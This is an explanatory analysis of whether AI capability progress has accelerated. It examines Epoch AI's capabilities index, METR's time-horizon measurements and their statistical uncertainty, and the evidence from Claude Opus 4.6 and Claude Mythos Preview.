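| Reasoning split | Two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest | A jump, a change of slope, or both |
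| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint, whichever has the lower BIC | At most one change of slope |
| Log-augmented linear | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | A very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | A rate that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | A steady upward curve |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | A rate that keeps multiplying |
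| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Growth to infinity by a fixed date |

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

The first two measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index and the logarithm of METR's horizon from Time Horizon 1.1. Because the second is a logarithm, fitting it with the exponential curve in the table means that the horizon itself grows superexponentially. The third was a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several competition and research-level benchmarks. It estimated each model's ability with much the same logistic formula as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but from individual questions rather than overall scores. The fourth was built in a similar way from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning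 code.

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well each predicted models left out of its fit. For METR's horizons, it fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024, measured the errors for those released in the following six months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. A curve that bends to fit noise will usually predict badly, so a separate penalty for extra parameters is less necessary.

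Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the main index, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast, so the series contains both a level shift and a slope change. But several curves that bend upward continuously also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI doesn't commit to a precise growth rate. The comparison is good evidence against a single straight line, but it gives little indication of which model should replace it.

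The conclusions also held when Epoch AI used only record-setting models, only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best score available on each day, or a version that rose smoothly between records. The smoothed version is a useful check because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions, so the benchmark may not reflect the gains seen elsewhere. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. For both reasons, the result is little evidence against a broader acceleration.

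The three positive results are less independent than they look. The mathematics index includes FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, which also contribute to the main index. The main index and METR's horizons may share the measurement artefact that Lewis suspects. Epoch AI didn't have to search through thousands of dates to find the reasoning split, but it had some hindsight, because it tested the split when reasoning models were already known to have done well.

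Epoch AI warns that the three measures are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to grade and developers have tried to improve performance. The evidence for faster progress since 2024 is strong for this kind of work, but there is much less of it for work that is hard to grade.

### A check against a later model

Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 gives some idea of which doubling time worked best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's revised suite. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later, on 5 February 2026. The table shows the horizon each doubling time predicts for Claude Opus 4.6, starting from 60 minutes and from either end of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's confidence interval (32 to 106 minutes).

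| Doubling time | Prediction from 60 minutes | Range from 32 to 106 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.2 hours | 1.7 to 5.6 hours |
| 131 days | 6.2 hours | 3.3 to 11.0 hours |
| 89 days | 14.8 hours | 7.9 to 26.2 hours |

METR's corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, which foxphilip describes as probably noisy in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Taken at face value, it implies a doubling time of 97 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

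The old seven-month doubling time predicted far too short a time horizon, even from the most favourable starting point. The other two rates are harder to tell apart, because a doubling time of 131 days predicts a horizon within an hour of the measured one if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was at the top of its interval. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is also wide.

The comparison also favours the two faster rates because METR calculated them using models up to November 2025, so only the last ten weeks of the period were new data for them. The 207-day line included no model later than o3, so it was a forecast for most of the period, and it was too low.

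### Reasoning models: a one-time gain or a lasting rate

The leading explanation for the change is that developers trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reasoning models also use more computing power to answer each question. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, and every model that set a record on their scale after the forecast date was a reasoning model.

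The speedup since 2024 could have been a one-time gain. When developers began to use reinforcement learning heavily, it took up a small share of their computing power, so they could increase it many times over at modest cost. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total computing budget. On this view, progress should then return to something like its old pace.

The jump at the start fits this account. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to the two groups of models, using data up to September 2026, and the line for reasoning models begins about five points above the other, which is roughly nine months of progress at the earlier rate. Foxphilip also notes that the chart of 80% horizons is more ambiguous about whether the trend changed in 2024, which suggests that the improvement was less clear at higher reliability.

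The measurements since then favour a lasting change so far. Reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with six for the others. By June 2026, the line for reasoning models was about 18 points above where the older line would have been. The initial jump accounts for about five of those points and the steeper slope for the other 13.

Progress also didn't slow during the period, as it should have if the gain had been wearing off. Between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the record rose from 136.6 to 150, or 14.8 points a year. Between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, it rose to 162.5, or 14.9 points a year.

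It is less clear that reasoning models caused all of the speedup. Epoch AI's best estimate for the breakpoint is April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out in September. This gap is only weak evidence that something else contributed, because a fitted line that can't jump has to bend early to reach a higher level in time. For example, the separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models, when extended, cross in February 2024.

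The scores of the other models are a more serious problem. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024, and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 a year later. Epoch AI counts both as non-reasoning models, yet the gain of 11 points in a year is not far below the rate for reasoning models. The average of six points a year is low because the record hardly moved in the year after GPT-4. Similarly, on METR's original suite, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about 29 minutes, longer than o1-preview's 22.

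These scores are very uncertain, but they suggest that progress had sped up before reasoning models became the leading models. Epoch AI acknowledges that the line between reasoning models and earlier ones isn't clean. Heavier reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, and a model could benefit from one without the others. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular cause.

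Even a temporary acceleration would leave models well ahead of the old trend. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months give 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the seven-month rate. If the old rate then returned, horizons would stay almost 11 times as long as the original line predicted, a level shift equal to two years of progress at the old rate. Until the old rate returns, a temporary acceleration and a lasting one produce the same measurements. The 21 months of steady progress up to June 2026 rule out an acceleration that ended quickly, but the current one could still prove temporary.

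## Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6: how much one data point should count

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Each set a record when METR measured its time horizon, but the confidence intervals were so wide that each model's true horizon could have been below the previous record or several times above it.

METR first estimated Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's January 2026 note on limitations, the author had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. At 80% success the horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. On the enlarged task suite described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50% horizon was 11% higher,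 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes.

METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours. In March, METR corrected a calculation error, which lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours and notes that the corrected estimate was twice that of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was only two months older.

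The first estimate caused alarm well outside the field. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report, described the mood as going "from feverish to panicked" because the trend seemed to be speeding up. A line through Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 alone would show the horizon more than doubling in ten weeks.

### Few tasks near the limit

METR's revised suite has 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. Running the same tasks more often doesn't help much, because repeated runs show how reliably a model does those tasks, not how it would do on others of similar length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 24,008 runs in METR's public data for this suite, all on the same 228 tasks.

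Most of the tasks also add little information about a strong model's horizon. On a logistic curve with a known slope, the information from a task is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's probability of success. That is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and 0.02 when *p* is 98%. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's chart, reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes, and 94% of the time on those that take between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours. Each of the 82 shortest tasks therefore counts for about a twelfth as much as a task the model has a 50% chance of completing.

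A simplified calculation shows how far one task can move the result. Suppose that *n* equally weighted tasks lie near the horizon, where *p* is about one half, and hold the slope β fixed. If the model solves one more of them, its horizon rises by about

1 / (β × *n* × 0.25) doublings.

If there are 30 tasks near the model's time horizon and the logistic slope is 0.4 per doubling of task length, roughly what METR's published horizons for Opus 4.6 imply, one extra success would raise the estimated horizon by a third of a doubling, from 12 hours to 15. With 120 such tasks, it would add less than an hour.

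The real fit is even more sensitive, because its slope can change too and some tasks carry more weight than others. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the original 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. METR's first study had the same problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks, but its horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours.

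The upper bound is looser than the lower one because the suite has no tasks longer than about 30 hours. METR can rule out a short horizon because Opus 4.6 succeeded on many tasks of several hours, but ruling out a long horizon requires failures on even longer tasks, and METR had few of those. When one of the random samples behind METR's interval omits most of the tasks that the model failed, the fitted curve doesn't fall to 50% until well past the longest task, so the upper bound of 66 hours is mostly extrapolation.

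Opus 4.5 provides a check on this explanation. METR said at the time that the upper bound of 20 hours was probably noise. After METR added more long tasks, the upper bound dropped from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks in the new suite, and its upper bound was more than five times its estimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded suite "nearly saturated".

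METR's staff said this publicly. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it", David Rein wrote on Twitter. Becker told Sky News that the team was "increasingly nervous" about the measurements it was publishing. A METR employee who replied to *You're gonna need a bigger boat* agreed that the suite could not accurately measure Opus 4.6's horizon and added that long tasks are hard to make even with enough money.

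### The March 2026 correction

The mistake that METR fixed on 3 March had made its fitted curves slightly too flat. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting program had been subtracting a penalty, β², from its measure of how well each curve matched the results, which pulled every slope towards zero. Such penalties, called regularization, are a common way to stop a fit from following noise.

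Flattening a curve makes a strong model's horizon too long and a weak model's too short. A strong model's many successes on short tasks hold the left end of its curve in place, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. A weak model's many failures hold the right end in place, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a shorter task length. The penalty had therefore made the trend slightly too steep, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

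For Opus 4.6, the correction was about 17%, or a quarter of a doubling. The interval from 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, so the mistake was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already reported. But it led METR to check how other reasonable choices would affect the estimate, and several changed it more than the correction did.

When METR replaced Opus 4.6's real results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones, the model's horizon surprisingly fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve flatter, and the flatter curve reaches 50% later. Easy tasks therefore do affect the horizon, contrary to what *You're gonna need a bigger boat* implies, by distorting the slope.

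METR also tried 11 other ways of fitting the success rates. Among the reasonable ones, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of related tasks at a time and predicted the model's results on it. The most accurate method used a single slope for all models. The table shows how this and other changes affect Opus 4.6's 50% horizon.

| Analysis | Opus 4.6's horizon |
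|---|---|
| First estimate, with the penalty | about 14.5 hours |
| Corrected estimate | 12 hours |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| One slope for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The figure for private tasks leaves out the 34 tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. Most models' horizons change by only 5% to 10% without them, but Opus 4.6's drops by 40%. Almost all of the difference comes from the public RE-Bench tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model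 had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation problems in general, the kind RE-Bench tests. The gain was probably real, but it was on one kind of task, and a handful of those tasks added almost five hours to the headline figure.

The adjustment for task lengths corrects a subtler bias. METR estimates that 80% of timed attempts by people are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest recorded times, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the lengths, measured how much the horizon changed, and extrapolated backwards to zero error. This method is very uncertain, since adding a realistic amount of error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the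 horizon.

None of these alternatives is clearly right, and all fall inside the original interval. But most lower the estimate, and by more for Opus 4.6 than for older models. METR found that errors in task lengths had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. A bias that grows as models approach the top of the suite raises the end of the trend line, which looks just like an acceleration.

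### The 80% horizon as a cross-check

If a model can really do much longer tasks than its predecessors, its 80% horizon should normally grow too. On METR's original suite, the average slope put the 80% horizon at about a fifth of the 50% horizon. At that ratio, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes would correspond to a 50% horizon of two and a quarter hours, and Opus 4.6's of about 70 minutes to just under six hours. The measured 50% horizons were twice as long, so both models had unusually flat curves.

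Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend line at 50% success, though well within its interval, and on the line or slightly below it at 80%. The apparent jump therefore did not appear in the part of the curve where METR has more tasks.

This is a reason for caution about the 12 hours, but it doesn't mean six hours is the better figure. The failures on easy tasks that lengthen the 50% horizon also shorten the 80% horizon. When METR replaced those failures with successes, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. One participant in the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, thought that estimates at 80% depended mainly on the analyst's prior assumptions. METR's version with one slope for all models avoids much of the distortion at both levels. It gives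 Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half and a 50% horizon of 8 hours 20 minutes.

### Weighting the measurement against the trend

The trend gave a rough prediction of Opus 4.6's horizon before anyone tested it. The best estimate combines that prediction with the measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Because errors in horizons are ratios, the calculation uses doublings as its unit.

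The two figures have to come from the same method. METR's first figure for GPT-5.2, before the correction, was 6 hours 34 minutes, and the corrected value in Lee's comparison is about six hours. From there, two months of growth at the 131-day doubling time would raise the best horizon to about eight hours. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon and doubling every 115 days, a rate between METR's two recent ones, also gives eight hours.

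A 95% interval covers about 3.9 standard errors. From 5 to 66 hours is 3.7 doublings, so the standard error *e* of the measurement is about one doubling. Suppose that models' true horizons scatter around the trend with a standard deviation *s* of half a doubling. This is plausible, because the scatter in METR's original data was about 0.6 doublings, and that included measurement error. The measurement's share of the weight is

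*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2.

In log₂ hours, the estimate is then 0.8 × log₂ 8 + 0.2 × log₂ 12 = 3.12, or about 8.7 hours. The measurement was 50% above the prediction, but it should raise the estimate by only about 8%. If METR had not corrected its mistake, the 14.5-hour figure would have given an estimate of 9.0 hours instead of 8.7. The uncertainty is still large, with a 95% range of about 5 to 16 hours.

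The measurement's weight depends heavily on how far models are assumed to scatter around the trend. If they typically fall a full doubling from it, the measurement and the prediction count equally, and the estimate is 9.8 hours. If they typically fall a quarter of a doubling away, the measurement has 6% of the weight, and the estimate is 8.2 hours.

Testing on more long tasks also increases a measurement's weight. METR added 17 long tasks to its suite, which reduced the standard error implied by Opus 4.5's interval from 0.9 doublings to 0.54. With the same scatter, the measurement's weight rises from 24% to 46%.

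The calculation assumes that the error is normally distributed in doublings, but the interval is lopsided. Its lower bound is 1.3 doublings below the measured value and its upper bound is 2.5 doublings above it. The prediction of eight hours is below the measured value, where the interval is narrower. Using only the lower half of the interval gives a standard error of 0.64 doublings, a weight of 38% for the measurement, and a combined estimate of 9.3 hours.

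The calculation also treats the trend as known. The 131-day and 89-day rates gave predictions of 6.2 and 14.8 hours, so a forecaster might reasonably be unsure of the line's position by 0.6 doublings. That uncertainty would also bring the weight to 38% and the estimate to 9.3 hours. The calculation leaves out biases in the other direction. If the measurement should have been 7 hours 38 minutes, as METR's adjustment for task lengths suggests, Opus 4.6 was not above the prediction.

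The METR employee who replied to *You're gonna need a bigger boat* defended the chart by arguing that differences between models are more certain than their separate intervals suggest, because the models share the same tasks. This is a good defence in general, but it is weaker for Opus 4.6. Removing the public tasks lowered that model's horizon by 40% and hardly changed most others, so much of its advantage depended on tasks that didn't favour the other models.

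### Why the last point moves the slope most

Forecasts depend mostly on the slope of the trend, and a measurement at the end of a series affects the slope more than one in the middle. In an ordinary least-squares fit, if a reading at date *tᵢ* is too high by δ doublings, the slope changes by

δ × (*tᵢ* − *t̄*) / Σ(*tⱼ* − *t̄*)²,

where *t̄* is the average release date. A reading at the average date has no effect on the slope. It lifts the whole line slightly. A high reading at the end tilts the line upwards, much as a push on the end of a seesaw moves it more than a push near the pivot.

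Suppose nine models are released three months apart over two years, with time horizons that double every 131 days. The last model has a horizon of 12 hours, but the line through the other eight predicts 8, so it is 0.58 doublings above the line. Refitting the line to include it shortens the doubling time to 124 days and raises the forecast for one year after the last model by 30%. If the middle model had been above the line by the same amount instead, the doubling time would have stayed at 131 days and the forecast would have risen by less than 5%.

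With only five models over one year, an equally surprising result for the last model would shorten the estimated doubling time to 112 days. This is a problem for anyone looking for a recent acceleration, because they have to rely most on the newest models, which METR measures least precisely.

Ordinary least squares makes this worse by giving every model equal weight. Older models' intervals typically spanned a factor of two in each direction, a standard error of about half a doubling. In a fit that weights each model by its combined scatter and measurement error, Opus 4.6 should count a little under half as much as an older model. The doubling time in the two-year example then falls only to 127 days. Todd concluded that a single data point, in his case a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, should have a minimal effect on the best-guess trend, and the same applies here.

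Some forecasters instead leave out the least reliable measurements. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits METR's horizons but omits models above 16 hours. Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, would keep full weight even though its interval extends to 66 hours. The cutoff also introduces bias. A model with a true horizon of 15 hours drops out if its estimate is more than an hour too high but stays in if its estimate is too low, so the remaining points near the limit are too low on average. The paper acknowledges that its uncertainty bands, which come from resampling the models, don't include uncertainty about METR's tasks. Weighting by precision avoids an arbitrary cutoff, though it still needs a believable interval for each model.

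### How often real jumps happen

The calculation so far assumes that Opus 4.6 belongs to the existing trend, but it might have been a real jump. History gives a rough idea of how likely a jump was before the measurement came in. The research group AI Impacts searched for sudden advances in 38 trends, including building heights, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early it arrived. If a quantity that had been growing by two units a year gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it represents at least 100 years of progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point was plainly outside any reasonable continuation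 of it.

The group found 88 discontinuities equal to at least ten years of progress. Only 14 of them were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. One event was the first nuclear weapon, which released about 4,500 times as much energy per unit of weight as TNT. Over the previous thousand years, explosives had improved only from about 0.5 to 2 times TNT. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust discontinuity. On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large, robust discontinuities.

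These figures are closer to an upper limit than to an average, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an independent survey, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author assumed that about a third of those, or 8% of the technologies surveyed, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of even ten years in its two AI cases, chess ratings and the 2012 image-recognition system AlexNet.

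A threshold of 100 years of progress doesn't fit a series that began in 2019, but the share of data points that are real jumps can still serve as a rough starting probability. Opus 4.6's measured lead over the prediction is 0.58 doublings, or about two and a half months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. If the measurement error is one doubling and the scatter half a doubling, that lead is only about half a standard deviation. Even a real jump of exactly that size would make the result just 1.15 times as likely as it would be without a jump. That would raise a starting probability of 1.4% to 1.6%, and one of 20% to 22%.

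The historical cases also show that identifying a jump depends on the curve one expected. AI Impacts found 11 discontinuities in the tonnage of Royal Navy ships when it assumed linear or exponential growth, and none when it assumed growth that was speeding up towards infinity. In other cases, the jump was the beginning of faster progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how a new class of materials sharply raised the record temperature for superconductivity in 1987, after which the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. A jump that later measurements confirm is therefore a good reason to look for a change of slope, but Opus 4.6 alone was not a confirmed jump.

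In April 2026, METR added GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to its chart, both with horizons of just under six hours. These results show that the field as a whole had not moved up to 12 hours, but they don't show that METR had overestimated Opus 4.6, because both models came from other companies. Anthropic also set the next record, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May.

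## Claude Mythos Preview: one jump on four yardsticks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 61 days after it released Opus 4.6. It gave access only to a small group of technology and cybersecurity companies, citing safety concerns. Some commentators saw the model as a sign that AI progress was speeding up again, while others thought it was roughly on the existing trend. Measurements supported both views. The table shows the model's lead over the earlier trend on each measure. A lead of five months means the trend would have taken another five months to reach the same score.

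| Measure | Compared with | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own capabilities index | Earlier Anthropic models | About 5 months |
| Public Epoch Capabilities Index (estimated) | The best models from any company | 1 to 2 months |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Growth from Opus 4.6 at the earlier rate | 2 to 4 months |
| Cybersecurity benchmarks combined | The best models since early 2025 | About 7 months |

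### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, introduced the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI uses the same logistic formula, but its data include hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public collection. Few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ones.

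Anthropic wanted to know whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. If capabilities were still rising in a straight line, AI could not be causing a large acceleration. Anthropic would have to investigate the cause if the trend had steepened.

Anthropic fitted a two-part line to its own models' scores to look for a bend. It used each model's best setting and left out models that didn't beat their predecessors. It calculated the slope ratio with a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, rather than searching for the best breakpoint. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of online notes about the system card, lists the slopes in points per year.

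| Breakpoint | Days before Mythos Preview | Earlier slope | Later slope | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 190 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 134 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The highest ratio is the least reliable, because with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the later part of the line covers only the gap between two models. The same lead also produces a larger ratio when the breakpoint is closer. If the earlier line rises by *b* points a year, and the last model comes *T* years after the breakpoint and is *E* points above that line, then a bent line through the last model has a slope ratio of

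1 + *E* / (*b* × *T*).

Anthropic later put the model's lead at 5.8 points and the earlier slope at 13.6 points a year. With those values, the formula gives ratios of 1.8, 2.2 and 3.6 for breakpoints 190, 134 and 61 days before the model. The published ratios differ somewhat because the models in between also affect the fit. But the choice of breakpoint alone can explain most of the range from 1.86 to 4.28.

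The ratio is just as sensitive to the announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, its lead would have shrunk to 3.5 points, and the ratio from Opus 4.6 would have been 1.8 instead of 3.6.

Anthropic's first AECI chart also had a mistake in its scale. Epoch AI sets the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points, but Anthropic gave that score to the improved version from October 2024, as *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* points out. Anthropic corrected this in its next system card. The mistake may be one reason the earlier slope fell from 15.7 points a year in the first document to 13.6 in the second. It doesn't affect the slope ratios, because stretching the scale changes both slopes by the same factor.

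The score was also uncertain. Anthropic calculated its error bars by repeating the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars for Mythos Preview were wide because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Removing whole groups of benchmarks or models left the slope ratio fairly stable, but Anthropic still considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

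### Anthropic's explanation of the gain

Anthropic accepts that its line bent upwards but attributes the gain to human research. It interviewed the people involved to confirm that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. These interviews are its most direct evidence, but the public can't check them, because Anthropic considers the details sensitive and has shared more of them only with external reviewers.

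Another of its arguments depends only on timing. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that produced the model, so any help from AI came from earlier, weaker models. In February, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive. Todd thinks that gain was too small to have caused the jump, even if the estimate was accurate.

Mythos Preview could have sped up the work on later models. Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic expects this gain to less than double the overall pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. The company estimates that doubling the pace would take a gain about ten times larger.

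*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the system card, contrasts this with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt calculates that a fourfold gain in productivity would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, which is close to double. But according to Todd, Greenblatt thinks the true productivity gain was nearer 1.6 times. The fourfold figure comes from an informal Slack poll with 130 responses, so it can't settle the matter. Anthropic also followed up early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own, and found that each contribution was smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind.

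### Opus 4.7 as a follow-up measurement

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after it announced Mythos Preview. It acknowledged that Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 with a line through eight earlier record-setting Claude models, ending with Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate (5.8/13.6 = 0.43 years). Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the line, which is less than a month of progress and within the margin of error.

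The cause of the jump had therefore not improved all of Anthropic's new models. The blogger Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its greater size. Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence on whether Mythos Preview would speed up Anthropic's later research, because Opus 4.7 came too soon to benefit much from Mythos Preview.

The follow-up also exposes a weakness in the slope-ratio test. Because the test leaves out models that don't set a record, Opus 4.7 had no effect on the ratio. If Mythos Preview was a high outlier, the test would keep it and leave out later models that returned to the old trend. At 13.6 points a year, the old trend would not reach Mythos Preview's score until September 2026. Until then, the test could detect another jump but not a return to the trend.

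### The public index

Epoch AI did not publish a score for Mythos Preview on its public index, so outsiders estimated one. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI forecasts, cites a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam as evidence that the model was "not actually far off trend". He argues that Mythos Preview was a real advance in coding but that there was no evidence of a similar advance in general ability.

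*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* says that Naam made the graph by converting Anthropic's AECI scores to the public scale, apparently with help from a Claude model, so it was not an independent measurement. Most of the converted scores matched the public ones, except the score for Claude 3 Opus. The conversion put Mythos Preview at about 161, which Todd reports was probably slightly too high because of the mistake in Anthropic's first chart. The graph was useful because it compared Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google, which the AECI chart had left out.

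*How good is Mythos?* gives estimates that don't depend on the AECI. Its author ran Anthropic's published benchmark scores through Epoch AI's public code. Using only benchmarks already in the index gave a score of 160.4, about one month ahead of the trend. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of coding problems, and adding a few other benchmarks raised the score to 161.5, or two months ahead. The uncertainty ranges were wide, from one month behind the trend to 3.7 months ahead for the first estimate and from 0.3 to 4.5 months ahead for the second.

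Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models is at about 159.5 points on 7 April. The two estimates are 0.9 and 2.0 points above it, or roughly three to seven weeks ahead at 14 points a year. Both fall inside Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record-setting model that week, which was 156.7 to 164.2, so neither would have been surprising.

Much of the difference between the two indices comes from which models are on the chart. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the public index in February, 2.2 points below the trend for the field. If Mythos Preview scored 161, Anthropic's best score rose by 6 points in 61 days, while the field's trend rose by 2.4. Anthropic had sped up compared with its own past, but more than half of the extra 3.6 points came from catching up with its competitors: 2.2 points brought it up to the trend, and about 1.5 put it ahead.

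### METR's time horizon

METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May. It estimated a 50% time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Several people had published forecasts before METR's result, so the result is a rare test of methods for converting other scores into time horizons.

The highest forecast, 87 hours, came from *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. It used the slope ratio of 4.28, which makes two months equal to about 8.6 months of progress at the normal pace. If horizons double every three months, that is 2.86 doublings, and 12 hours × 2^2.86 is 87 hours. The author thought the jump was likely to be an outlier but also calculated what would happen if horizons kept doubling every month. The best model would then have a horizon of 11,136 hours by the end of 2026, or more than five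 years of full-time work.

The weak step was treating the slope ratio as a measure of the model's improvement. The author's own reading of Anthropic's chart gave a gain of about 8 points. At Epoch AI's rough conversion of 5 points per doubling, that is 1.6 doublings, which would raise the horizon from 12 hours to about 36.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* converted AECI scores to time horizons more directly. It read each model's score off Anthropic's chart and fitted a line relating the scores to the logarithm of METR's horizons. The fit at 50% success had an R² above 0.99. For Mythos Preview, the paper predicted a horizon of 40.3 hours at 50% success and 5.5 hours at 80%. It warned that METR would probably not report so high a 50% figure, because METR's longest task takes people 30 hours.

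Another forecaster used SWE-bench Verified, where the best Claude score had risen from 80.8% to 93.9%. The forecaster assumed that the chance of success falls with task length as steeply as it had for earlier models, and estimated that the 50% horizon had grown from 6 hours to 34.4 hours in 61 days, doubling every 24 days. The same growth from METR's starting point of 12 hours would have given a horizon of 69 hours.

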